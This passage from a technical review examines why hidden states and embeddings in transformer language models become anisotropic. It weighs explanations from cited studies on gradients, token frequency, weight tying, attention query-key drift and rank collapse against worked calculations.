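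The directions taken from hidden states usually had much more energy than the comparison directions. At the input to OLMo-1B's last layer, they had 66 times as much early in training and 27 times as much in the last 30% of training. For the larger EuroBERT model, the ratio was 21 early and only 1.6 late. Bernas and colleagues conclude that anisotropy forms mainly in the early phase, when the effect is strongest. But in the middle of ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder, the ratio rose from 66 to 337.

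They also removed the estimated directions from the gradient and measured how evenly the rest was spread. In the middle of the larger EuroBERT, early in training, this improved the isotropy score by 24%, while removing the perpendicular directions slightly worsened it. Late in training the improvement was 1.8%, and in the last layers of two Pythia models, removing the estimated directions slightly worsened the score.

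These are real measurements across several model families, but they are weaker support for the theory than they appear. The gradient matrix in the test is a sum over positions,

B = Σ_j δ_j x_jᵀ

where x_j is the centered hidden state and δ_j the error signal. Each term lies along the direction of its hidden state, so the gradient has to be large where the hidden states vary most. Suppose the error signals were pure noise, independent of the hidden states. The expected energy of B in any direction would then be proportional to the variance of the hidden states in that direction. If the estimated tangent directions had 20 times the variance of the others, the ratio would be about 20 without any preference on the part of the loss.

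Comparing against random perpendicular directions does not fix this, because those also have low variance. A better control would be to shuffle the error signals among positions and check whether the real gradients align more with the tangent directions than gradients computed from the shuffled signals do. The current test shows that gradients follow the directions in which hidden states already vary and that these directions partly persist through training, but it does not show that the skew in token frequencies determined them.

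### Clusters and classification

Some anisotropy may come from the task of predicting the next token. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argued in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy conflicts with sorting vectors into classes. A linear classifier works best when vectors with the same label gather near one point, far from the points for other labels. Next-token prediction is also a classification task, with the output embeddings as the class vectors.

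One study measured isotropy with IsoScore, which subtracts the mean and checks whether the variance is equal in all principal directions. It measured clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a vector's average distance to vectors with the same label against its average distance to those in the nearest other group. In the study's derivation, good clusters require small distances within each group, while isotropy requires large distances between all pairs, so both are possible only if no two vectors share a label.

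This conclusion fails for three tight clusters of equal size placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane. The clusters are perfectly separated, yet the variance is the same in every direction, so the points are perfectly isotropic by IsoScore. The derivation goes wrong because IsoScore depends on how variance is divided among directions, not on its total. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they dropped the denominator that accounts for this difference, and that their formal treatment is not thorough.

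A narrower version does hold. If every class collapses to a single point, K classes can vary in at most K − 1 dimensions, so two classes lie on a line and cannot be isotropic in any larger space. This explains their experiments well. They took existing vectors for sentences or words, attached a linear classifier and adjusted the vectors themselves for 1,000 steps on four tasks. One task had vectors with 384 coordinates but only two labels, positive and negative reviews. In every task the clusters became clearer and IsoScore fell, with correlations between the two from −0.81 to −0.98.

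The skew in token frequencies might push a language model's final hidden states into a few directions, even though the vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden states have dimensions. Just 85 tokens make up half of Biś and colleagues' news text. If the hidden states before each of these tokens collapsed to a single point, half of all final hidden states would lie within 84 dimensions. Real text does not allow a full collapse, because many contexts have several likely continuations, but a tendency to collapse could still concentrate the variance.

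Clustering by next token could not by itself produce the high average cosines of many models. If the hidden states for each next token pointed in their own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, the average cosine would be about the probability that two random positions have the same next token. Under Zipf's law with 128,256 tokens, that probability is about 0.01, whereas Holmström and colleagues found average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth. Clustering by next token may therefore help explain why variance is concentrated, but the high average cosines require a component that nearly all hidden states share.

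Mickus and colleagues expect the final vectors of networks trained on classification to be anisotropic. In transformers, they expect this anisotropy to spread to some extent to earlier layers, because each layer mostly adds to the vector it receives. Their experiments cannot test whether it spreads, since they adjusted the vectors directly, with no layers in between.

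## From output embeddings to hidden states: weight tying and the frequency prior

Most accounts of anisotropy explain why output embeddings crowd together and assume that hidden states do the same. Output embeddings affect the rest of the model through the gradient from the loss and, in a model with weight tying, by also serving as the input embeddings. Adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change that gradient, so weight tying is the main way such a shift could reach the hidden states. Hidden states may also share a component because it helps the model predict common tokens more often than rare ones.

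### What the output layer passes back

Adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the gradient for the hidden state. That gradient, Σ_i p_i e_i − e_t, is the probability-weighted mean of the output embeddings minus the embedding of the correct token t, so the added vector cancels.

If three tokens have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their probability-weighted mean embedding is (0.6, 0.2). If the first token is correct, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is this mean minus the first embedding, or (−0.4, 0.2). Adding (5, 5) to all three embeddings raises their average cosine similarity from −0.33 to 0.99 but leaves the gradient unchanged, because the weighted mean becomes (5.6, 5.2) and the correct embedding becomes (6, 5).

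This invariance follows from algebra and holds for any softmax layer with cross-entropy loss in exact arithmetic. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* lists it as a known fact. In the paper's experiments, at learning rates where training was stable, centering did not change the spread of the scores beyond small random differences.

In the same experiments, final hidden states aligned with the mean output embedding in runs prone to divergence, even without weight tying. The algebra shows that the mean embedding cannot have caused this alignment through the loss, but Adam moves the mean embedding along any component the hidden states share. The hidden states therefore probably influenced the embeddings rather than the reverse, although rounding errors are large in such runs and could obscure the cause.

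The invariance covers only a shift common to all output embeddings, so the shape of their cloud could still affect hidden states. The gradient for h can also be written as Σ_i p_i (e_i − e_t), a sum of differences between embeddings. If those differences spanned only a few directions, the loss could push the final hidden state only in those directions. Even this effect seems weak in practice, since Kulkarni and colleagues found that the geometry of the output embeddings varied widely between models while that of the final hidden states hardly changed.

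Several recent models, including the OLMo family, are trained with z-loss, which also breaks the invariance. Z-loss is a penalty on (log S)², where S is the sum of exp(score) over the vocabulary. The penalty is smallest at S = 1, which requires an average score of −10.8 or lower for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The average score is μ · h, where μ is the mean output embedding and h is the final hidden state, so every final hidden state would have a clearly negative dot product with μ. If μ has length 1 and the hidden states have length 32, this alone would make the average cosine similarity between hidden states at least 0.11. These figures are derived rather than measured, and S may not reach 1 because the penalty usually has a small weight. Average scores were, however, negative under z-loss in the centering experiments.

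### Weight tying

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues presented representation degeneration as a potential flaw of weight tying. With tying, the mean embedding μ is also part of every token's input, where *Output Embedding Centering* describes it as an effective bias term.

The effect of μ several layers later depends on what the layers add. The 12-layer GPT-2 ties its weights, and its mean embedding is 0.52 times as long as a typical one. The token vectors entering the first layer should therefore have an average cosine of about 0.27, by the ratio formula. If the layers then added vectors in unrelated directions until the hidden states were twice as long, the cosine would fall to 0.07, but Ethayarajh measured about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. This rough calculation suggests that GPT-2's layers add a shared component of their own and that the inherited shift explains only part of the anisotropy.

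In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. They fitted a linear map between the tied matrix and each untied matrix, then measured the cosine between the two vectors for each token. The average cosine was 0.72 with the untied output embeddings and 0.53 with the untied input embeddings. When they compared GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, with Pythia-2.8B, which is not, the averages were 0.64 for the output embeddings and 0.51 for the input embeddings. A linear map can carry one mean onto another, so part of the resemblance may come from a mean shift that the tied and output matrices share.

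They also found that untied input embeddings change little early in training. After 20,000 steps, the untied OLMo model's input embeddings still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for its output embeddings. This is one reason untied input embeddings tend to be nearly isotropic.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to gradient size. In a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps. As a causal test, they multiplied the input-side gradients by five and trained for 10,000 steps. Similarity to the untied input embeddings rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output embeddings fell from 0.384 to 0.369.

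The changes go in the predicted direction, but they are tiny. If the gradients otherwise stay the same, multiplying the input gradients by five shifts the split between input and output from 30:70 to about 68:32, yet the matrix still looked much more like an output matrix. Gradient size therefore seems to explain little. A likelier reason is that the output layer updates a rare token's embedding at every prediction, while the input gradient is zero, even after scaling, unless the token occurs in the batch.

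The evidence for hidden states is indirect. Lopardo and colleagues trained a linear map at each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction and measured the remaining mismatch. At the input, the mismatch was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap between the models narrowed with depth. This is consistent with tying having an effect that fades as later layers add to the hidden state. However, the mismatch does not measure anisotropy, and the two models were trained on different versions of their data set.

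*Output Embedding Centering* has the best-controlled comparison of tied and untied models, with matched runs at five sizes and seven learning rates. Without centering, high learning rates hurt the tied models less at every size. At 16 million parameters, the loss averaged over the learning rates was 0.05 above its best value for the tied models and 0.31 above for the untied ones. At 221 million, the gaps were 0.33 and 0.41. One possible reason is that shifting the embeddings in a tied model changes the loss through the input, so the gradient can counteract the shift.

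Neither the reported results nor those of *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* include cosines between hidden states. Measuring them in either set of tied models could answer the question, since each set pairs runs with and without a large mean shift. Machina and Mercer suspected that untying makes large models more isotropic, but called for a proper ablation study to confirm it. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured hidden-state anisotropy in models that differ only in tying.

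Hidden states can be anisotropic without weight tying. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their weights, but those with 8 billion or more don't, and neither do the larger Llama 3 models. Holmström and colleagues found that the untied Qwen3-8B is as anisotropic in its middle layers as OPT-6.7B, which ties its weights.

### How a constant component can encode frequency

Suppose every final hidden state is the sum of a constant vector c and a remainder r that depends on the context. The probabilities then split into two factors:

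p_i ∝ exp(e_i · c) · exp(e_i · r)

If e_i · c equals the logarithm of token i's frequency in the training text, plus any constant, the first factor is proportional to that frequency. The model's prediction is then the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency regardless of context, adjusted by r. In this account, the hidden states are anisotropic because sharing the component c helps the model match token frequencies.

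Training pushes c in this direction from the start. Let f_i be the frequency of token i and p̄_i its predicted probability averaged over the text. Averaging the gradient for h over all positions gives

gradient for c = Σ_i (p̄_i − f_i) · e_i

At first the predictions are nearly uniform, so c moves toward the frequency-weighted mean of the output embeddings and away from their plain mean, and therefore toward the common tokens. Once the hidden states share c, the embeddings of common tokens move toward c on average and those of rare tokens move away, which makes c a better indicator of frequency. Both movements stop when the average predictions match the frequencies. Differences in frequency can therefore produce the mutual reinforcement that Biś and colleagues suggested, but a mean shift cannot. This is also a derivation, and it assumes that training can adjust c directly, as it can adjust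 the bias of a final layer normalization.

The argument does not determine how anisotropic the hidden states become, because that depends partly on how far apart the token embeddings lie along c. To make one token a thousand times as likely as another, their scores from c must differ by 6.9. If their embeddings lie 2 apart along c, then c has to be about 3.5 long. With hidden states of length 28, c then contributes 0.015 to the average cosine. If the embeddings lie 0.5 apart, c has to be 13.8 long and contributes 0.24.

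### The bias in BERT and GPT-2

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, tested the idea on a vector that is exactly constant, the learned bias b that the last layer normalization adds to every final hidden state. They ran two BERT and four GPT-2 models on 5,000 text sequences and compared the average predicted distribution with word frequencies in the training data, first with b and then without it. The divergence below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. The correlation is between b · e_i and the frequency of token i.

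| Model | Correlation | Divergence with b | Divergence without b | Perplexity with b | Perplexity without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.39 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.39 | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

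Removing b made common words less likely and rare words more likely in every model. This is good causal evidence that b encodes word frequency in BERT and the smaller GPT-2 models. In the two largest GPT-2 models, b still points roughly along the frequency direction, but removing it has little effect. Their predictions match word frequencies as well as the small model's do, so other parts of the network must supply most of the frequency information.

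The bias also adapts to new text. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequencies in the original data fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

In BERT-base, removing the direction of b from the output embeddings lowered their average cosine from 0.15 to 0.09. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that the frequency direction causes some of the anisotropy. But encoding frequency requires only that embeddings differ along b, whereas most of their average cosine comes from what they have in common. That common part has no effect on the predictions, so the frequency prior can be encoded without it. The common part fits the Adam account better, in which the mean embedding drifts along the component that hidden states share.

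In the other measurement, the hidden states just before the model adds b had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with b, not far above the 0.03 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The shared component along b therefore appears only at the last step, so b cannot account for anisotropy in earlier layers.

### A bias on the scores

A model could also store token frequencies in a separate bias added to each token's score. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) found that in translation models with such a bias, its values barely change during training. This may be because the bias is learned more slowly than the embeddings. With gradient descent, an update to e_i changes the token's score by ‖h‖² times as much as the matching update to its bias, and ‖h‖² is about 512 for normalized hidden states with 512 coordinates. The embeddings and the shared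 component can therefore pick up the frequencies long before the bias does.

Meister and colleagues then set the bias to the logarithm of each token's frequency before training. On five of six data sets, translation quality was comparable or better. In a standard model, the predicted probability of the correct token rises with its frequency. In the new model, this trend appeared to reverse once the researchers left out the bias. The reversal suggests that the rest of the network no longer needed to encode frequency.

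If the frequency prior makes hidden states share a component, a model that is given the prior instead of having to learn it should have less anisotropic final hidden states. Measuring this would test the explanation directly, but Meister and colleagues left the effect on the embedding space to future work.

Their experiments also show that the prior appears early. After the first few hundred updates, the models predicted roughly the unigram distribution in every context. This means that the component shared by the final hidden states must outweigh their differences, at least in directions that affect the scores.

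### Larger models

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a frequency direction in newer models, most of which have no b. Using only the output embeddings and token counts from a large text collection, they solved a least-squares problem for the vector d whose dot products with the embeddings best match the log frequencies. A single direction reproduced the unigram distribution well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models of 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, but no direction did so for untrained matrices. In Pythia, the error fell tenfold within a few hundred training steps, even in large models whose output embeddings end up nearly isotropic. Embeddings can therefore have a clear frequency direction without being strongly anisotropic.

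Liu and colleagues then measured how much of d each final hidden state contains:

λ = (d · h) / ‖d‖²

A λ of 1 corresponds to the full unigram prior and a λ of 0 to none. On 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell toward a plateau as the context grew. It stayed high when the words were shuffled and jumped back up at the start of a spliced-in article. The plateau was lower in larger models. Doubling the width of the hidden states reduced its absolute value to roughly a quarter, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was negative.

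The frequency component therefore varies across positions in these models. Its average over positions contributes to the mean shift, while its variation concentrates variance in one direction. Its contribution to the average cosine is roughly (average λ · ‖d‖ / ‖h‖)², so λ alone does not determine the size of that contribution. If this account is right, the cosine between final hidden states should fall along a passage and stay higher in shuffled text. Liu and colleagues tracked λ but not the cosine.

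A hidden state with a low λ can also still favor common tokens. Suppose the first coordinate of every output embedding is the token's log frequency, and the second is the log frequency plus noise. The least-squares fit uses only the first coordinate, so a hidden state along the second has λ = 0 but favors common tokens just as strongly. The part of h perpendicular to d can affect how strongly h favors common tokens whenever the embeddings' components along different directions are correlated, which is normal in anisotropic embeddings. The negative λ in Llama-3.1-70B is therefore weak evidence that the model suppresses common tokens.

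Rescaling the component during text generation gives causal evidence that it matters. Multiplying λ by 0.65 at every token cut the errors of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on math word problems by 14.3%, while equally large changes in a random direction only made performance worse. The best setting reduced errors in all nine models tested, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two, and choosing the best of several settings biases the result toward improvement.

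In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with λ by measuring frequency in the scores themselves. In two Pythia models and GPT-2 small, they found individual neurons in the last layer that move the predictions toward or away from the unigram distribution. One neuron in Pythia-410M moves the predictions closer to that distribution by lowering the scores of common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts those tokens too often. The frequency component can therefore be useful with either sign, and contributions of opposite sign partly cancel in an average cosine.

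Stolfo and colleagues also described a useful component that is unrelated to frequency. About a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small have almost no effect on the scores, yet some neurons write strongly into them. This lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalization shrinks everything else and the model becomes less confident. They found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2. Suppose two hidden states are perpendicular and each has length 3. Adding the same component of length 4 to both, in directions that don't affect the scores, raises their cosine from 0 to 0.64 and shrinks their scores to 60% of their previous values. Stolfo and colleagues did not measure how much this contributes to anisotropy.

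These components all act at the final normalization and the output layer. In most recent decoders, however, the average cosine similarity between hidden states is highest in the middle of the network and drops sharply in the last layers. If the shared component mainly set token frequencies or confidence, it should persist or grow toward the output. Instead, the last layers seem to remove most of it, so the anisotropy at mid-depth needs a cause inside the layers.

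## Self-attention as a source of anisotropy

Self-attention is a plausible source of anisotropy that arises inside the layers, because it is the only step in a transformer that mixes vectors from different positions. Researchers explain its role in nearly opposite ways. Godey and colleagues argue that attention has to concentrate on a few tokens, which pushes the vectors it compares away from the origin. In a separate theoretical literature, researchers start from attention that spreads over many tokens and find that repeated averaging makes the vectors in a text similar.

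### Queries, keys and sharp attention

Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. In one head, learned matrices and biases turn the vector x_i at position i into a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q

k_i = W_K x_i + b_K

v_i = W_V x_i + b_V

The head scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights:

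score: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h

attention weight: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

output: o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d_h is the number of coordinates per head, 64 in BERT-base. In a decoder, the sums run only over the current and earlier positions. Another matrix maps the heads' outputs back to full width, and the layer adds the result to the unchanged x_i through a residual, or skip, connection.

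Attention is sharp when a few positions receive most of the weight, which means the weights have low entropy. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the output is close to a plain average. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

### The argument and its two experiments

Godey and colleagues argue that training favors sharp attention, which needs scores of large magnitude. Queries and keys produce such scores easily if both drift away from the origin along a shared line, in the same or in opposite directions. This drift is anisotropy, and Godey and colleagues suggest that it explains the anisotropy of hidden states. They came to this view after finding anisotropy in speech and vision transformers too, where rare words cannot be the cause.

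Their first experiment used a single BERT-style block with random, untrained weights. They drew 16 sequences of 512 vectors from a random embedding table and added the same vector b, in a random direction, to every input. They then lengthened b step by step to imitate a growing mean shift. At every length of b, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. As b grew, the attention scores moved away from zero. The largest attention weights rose and the smallest fell, though only slightly when b was short.

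They also found that inputs and outputs are equally long when b has a certain length, which is close to the length of trained BERT's hidden states, and took this as a hint that representations settle at that length. A simpler explanation is that a BERT block ends in layer normalization, which at initialization gives every output a length of √768, or about 27.7, regardless of the input.

The whole block produces the small rise in cosine, and attention may not be the source. In a block with BERT's standard starting weights (standard deviation 0.02), no biases, and b equal to zero, uniform attention over 512 unrelated vectors raises the average cosine by only about 0.0002. The feed-forward part of the block, which processes each position separately, raises it by about 0.012 because its activation function (GELU) has a positive average output. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of models that embed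 images and text together, found the same effect in random networks without attention. Their average cosine hardly rose without activation functions, but reached 0.99 after two layers with sigmoid activations. Attention contributes more than the feed-forward part once b is sizable. If the inputs have an average cosine of 0.5, the same rough calculation gives a rise of about 0.02 from attention and 0.001 from the feed-forward part.

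*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, stopped at this experiment. It left open whether a shift helps attention to sharpen or whether training sharpens attention, which causes the shift. The 2024 paper therefore tracked queries and keys through training in MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models with saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 128 samples of Wikipedia text through the model, averaged each head's queries and keys separately, and took the cosine between the two averages.

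During training, the mean query and mean key in almost all heads came to lie along the same line, pointing the same way in the early layers and opposite ways in the late ones. Chance does not explain this alignment, because two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125. In the example heads, the means began to drift in a common direction within the first few steps, but in opposite directions only after 8% of training. Runs with other random seeds gave similar results. Meanwhile, the product of the two means grew in magnitude and the entropy of attention fell in all layers.

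The paper acknowledges that it correlates factors without identifying causes, and that it does not show that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys.

### What a shared drift can do for attention

Sharp attention does not require anisotropic keys. For example, a head with 64 dimensions could have 128 keys of length 8, one in each direction along each axis, with each query equal to its own key. Each query then has a scaled score of 8 with its own key, −8 with the opposite key and 0 with the other 126, so 96% of its attention weight goes to one position. The keys still average to zero and have equal variance in every direction.

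A more serious problem concerns the product of the means. Write each query as the mean query plus a remainder, q_i = q̄ + q̃_i, and each key as k_j = k̄ + k̃_j. Up to the factor 1/√d_h, the score is

q_i · k_j = q̄ · k̄ + q̃_i · k̄ + q̄ · k̃_j + q̃_i · k̃_j

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax, just as a shift common to all output embeddings does. One of them, q̄ · k̄, is the quantity that grew during training in MultiBERT, but its growth by itself does not sharpen the attention distribution.

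In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) confirmed this in trained models by changing the key bias b_K, which shifts all of a head's keys together. They replaced every key bias in a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The same change to the query biases cut accuracy to 70.1%. GPT-2 and RoBERTa models trained from scratch without key biases ended with practically the same loss as models with them.

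Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In these models, the component that keys share after rotation cancels out in the softmax, as *HeadQ* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys, also describes. A component shared before rotation can still affect attention, since it may favor some distances between tokens over others.

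Drift in the queries does have a function, through the term q̄ · k̃_j, which depends on the token but is the same for every query. Tokens whose keys lie farther along q̄ therefore receive more attention from every query. This must also be what sharpened attention in the untrained block, where attention from every query in a sequence increasingly concentrates on the same tokens as b grows.

Trained models make heavy use of this term. Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, note that the 2024 paper gave no clear interpretation of the drift, and they offer one. In every head they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, the mean of the queries was clearly nonzero along one direction and close to zero along all others. A key's component along this direction predicts how much attention its position will receive on average. The prediction is accurate enough that a program can keep only one key in 32,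 discarding those predicted to receive little attention, and the model still finds a fact buried in a long text 99% of the time. In most heads the average key has a negative dot product with the mean query, but the sign doesn't matter because attention depends only on differences between keys.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) computes a score for each token from its vector and adds it to the token's query-key scores before the softmax. During training, the added score comes to approximate the average query-key score that the token receives, more closely in deeper layers. If queries drift in order to provide this kind of score, models that add it explicitly should need less drift.

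The sharp-attention argument is therefore best defended as a narrower claim, that query drift helps a head focus on the same tokens whatever the query. Drift does not help the head attend to different tokens for different queries, because that depends on the last term, q̃_i · k̃_j. The fall in entropy in MultiBERT could come from query drift or from this last term. Subtracting the mean query from all queries and measuring entropy again would separate the two, but Godey and colleagues did not try this.

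A construction by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, shows how drift and sharpness can coexist without one causing the other. To prove how much memory attention needs, they built keys and queries of the form

k_i = r_k (√α u_i + √β e_0 + √(1 − α − β) e_K)

q_i = r_q (√α u_i − √β e_0 + √(1 − α − β) e_Q)

Here r_k and r_q are the lengths of the keys and queries, the u_i are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, and e_0, e_K and e_Q are further directions perpendicular to them. The keys all shift one way along e_0 and the queries shift the opposite way. A query's score is (α − β) r_k r_q / √d_h with its own key and about −β r_k r_q / √d_h with other keys. The shift contributes the same −β term to both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. With 128 coordinates per head, lengths of 17 (typical of real models) and α = 0.4, the matching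 key scores about 10 higher than any other and gets roughly 27,000 times the weight. Chen and colleagues use the shift to keep the cosines between queries and keys small, as they are in practice. They list why transformers learn this geometry as an open problem.

### Whether the drift must come from hidden states

Queries and keys exist only inside a head. The layer adds averaged values to the hidden states, never the queries or keys, so anisotropy in the latter is not yet anisotropy in the hidden states. The two are connected through the means. If x̄ is the average vector entering the head,

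q̄ = W_Q x̄ + b_Q and k̄ = W_K x̄ + b_K

A query bias can thus produce query drift even if hidden states average to zero. The untrained block seems to be an example. Godey and colleagues noticed that its queries and keys were anisotropic before they added any shift, and suspected that the initial parameters were the cause. The random embeddings average to nearly zero, so by these formulas the common component must have come from the biases.

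The key bias b_K, by contrast, has no effect on the loss without rotary encoding, so its gradient is zero and training should leave it near its starting value, apart from rounding errors that Adam can enlarge. The large drift of the keys in MultiBERT must then have come through W_K x̄, from a component that the hidden states already shared. Because this drift does not affect attention, it looks like a result of shifted hidden states rather than a cause.

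The mean query and mean key may also align because of their gradients. The gradient for a query is a weighted sum of differences between keys, and the gradient for a key is a weighted sum of queries. If queries grow along some direction, the keys spread along it, which moves the queries further. This growth would put both means on one line, pointing in the same or opposite directions, as in MultiBERT. Training could therefore align the means even if a large q̄ · k̄ has no benefit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

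Many recent models have no bias terms; *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) finds none in 13 of the 18 models it examines. In such a model, W_Q x̄ is the only source of query drift. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that, in attention without normalization, softmax cancels whatever query and key biases contribute, or else the model can recover it from a constant direction in the hidden states. So if a head benefits from preferring some tokens regardless of the query, there is a training incentive to keep a constant component in the hidden states. Attention can therefore cause hidden-state anisotropy, and this incentive explains the drift better than the need for large products does.

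However, the constant component can be very small. Suppose it holds 1% of the squared length of each hidden state, so the average cosine between hidden states is about 0.01. If W_Q stretches this component ten times as much as the rest of the vector, the component makes up about half the squared length of the query. The queries then have an average cosine of about 0.5, even though the hidden states are almost isotropic.

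Measurements on newer models also show no close link between query-key alignment and anisotropy. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between the mean query and mean key at four depths in three 8-billion-parameter models. It ranged from −0.58 to −0.73 in Llama 3.1 and from −0.61 to −0.72 in Ministral 3, but from −0.15 to 0.07 in Qwen3. Yet Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between hidden states at mid-depth in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 applies a separate normalization to its queries and keys, which may change their geometry, and averaging after rotary encoding hides part of any drift. Still, hidden states can evidently be extremely anisotropic in a model whose mean queries and keys hardly align.

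### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, and these averages differ less from one another than the values themselves do. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each token's attention weights are 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. If the values are just the token vectors, the difference between the two tokens shrinks to a fifth of its original size after one layer and to a twenty-fifth after two.

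Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that token vectors converge at a cubic rate when attention layers are stacked. Each token's vector can be written as a common vector x plus a remainder r_i. After cancellation in the softmax, the attention score has two parts: one combines x with r_j and is the same for every query, and the other combines r_i with r_j. If only the first part were present, every position would use the same weights, and the tokens would become identical in a single layer. The second part keeps them distinct, but it is a product of two remainders, and attention's weighted average multiplies it by a third remainder. The new remainder is therefore proportional to the cube of the old one. With a constant of 1, remainders of 0.1 shrink to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two.

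For a network made only of attention layers with one head each, the bound after L layers is

‖remainder_L‖ ≤ (4β/√d_h)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖remainder_0‖^(3^L)

where β limits the size of the weights. The bound guarantees convergence if 4β is below √d_h and the first remainders are small. A matrix whose rows are all equal has rank 1, hence the name rank collapse.

Query drift connects the two lines of research because it provides the part of the score that is the same for every query. This shared part can make attention very sharp, but it also makes all positions attend to the same tokens and so receive the same output. Sharp attention therefore prevents tokens from becoming alike only if different positions use different weights.

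Dong and colleagues tested the theorem on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet with excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. In both untrained and trained networks, the token representations in each text quickly became identical when they removed the skip connections, but not when they kept them. The researchers caution that removing skip connections from a trained network gives its other parts inputs unlike those they received in training, so the test provides little evidence about how feed-forward layers behave in normal use.

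### Residual connections

A skip connection preserves the differences between tokens, because part of every vector bypasses attention. But these differences can still become small relative to what the tokens share. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) derives this for random weights and uniform attention. Under these assumptions, every attention layer adds the same vector to all the tokens of a text. If α is the strength of the attention branch, the squared length of the shared part grows by a factor of 1 + α² per layer relative to the differences.

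With α = 1, the factor is 2. In a text of 128 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the shared part starts at 1/128 of the squared length and reaches one half after 7 layers and 97% after 12. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) likewise reports correlations close to 1 at initialization after 12 layers. With α² = 1/L in a network of L layers, the shared part grows by a factor of at most e (about 2.7) over the whole network, and in the 128-vector example it never exceeds about 2%.

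Representations can become alike in this sense without losing rank. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, a 2026 analysis of collapse, finds that rank stays stable in networks with residual connections and falls to 1 without them. A set of vectors with full rank can have an average cosine similarity near 1 if it lies far enough from the origin, as the hidden states of OPT-6.7B do.

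High similarity between tokens at initialization also hinders learning. Noci and colleagues calculate that the norm of the gradient for the query and key matrices is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between tokens. At ρ = 0.9, the gradient is a tenth of its size at ρ = 0. Under complete collapse it vanishes, so the heads cannot learn to tell tokens apart. Training also fails if attention is too sharp at initialization. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) maps a region of trainable initial weights between these two extremes. Working models therefore tend to start outside the regime that rank-collapse theory describes.

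### Normalization and feed-forward layers

The effect of averaging depends a good deal on where a model normalizes. BERT and the original transformer use Post-Norm, which normalizes after each addition to the residual stream. GPT-2 and most later decoders use Pre-Norm, which normalizes only the copy that enters attention or the feed-forward layer. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at initialization. In Post-Norm, attention's contribution relative to the vector it is added to is the same in every layer, about one ninth of that vector's squared length with the paper's starting weights. In Pre-Norm, the residual stream keeps growing, so attention's relative contribution shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

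Under the growth rule above, the shared part would grow about 157-fold relative to the differences over 48 Post-Norm layers, but only about 1.6-fold over 48 Pre-Norm layers. These figures are rough because a decoder averages over earlier tokens only.

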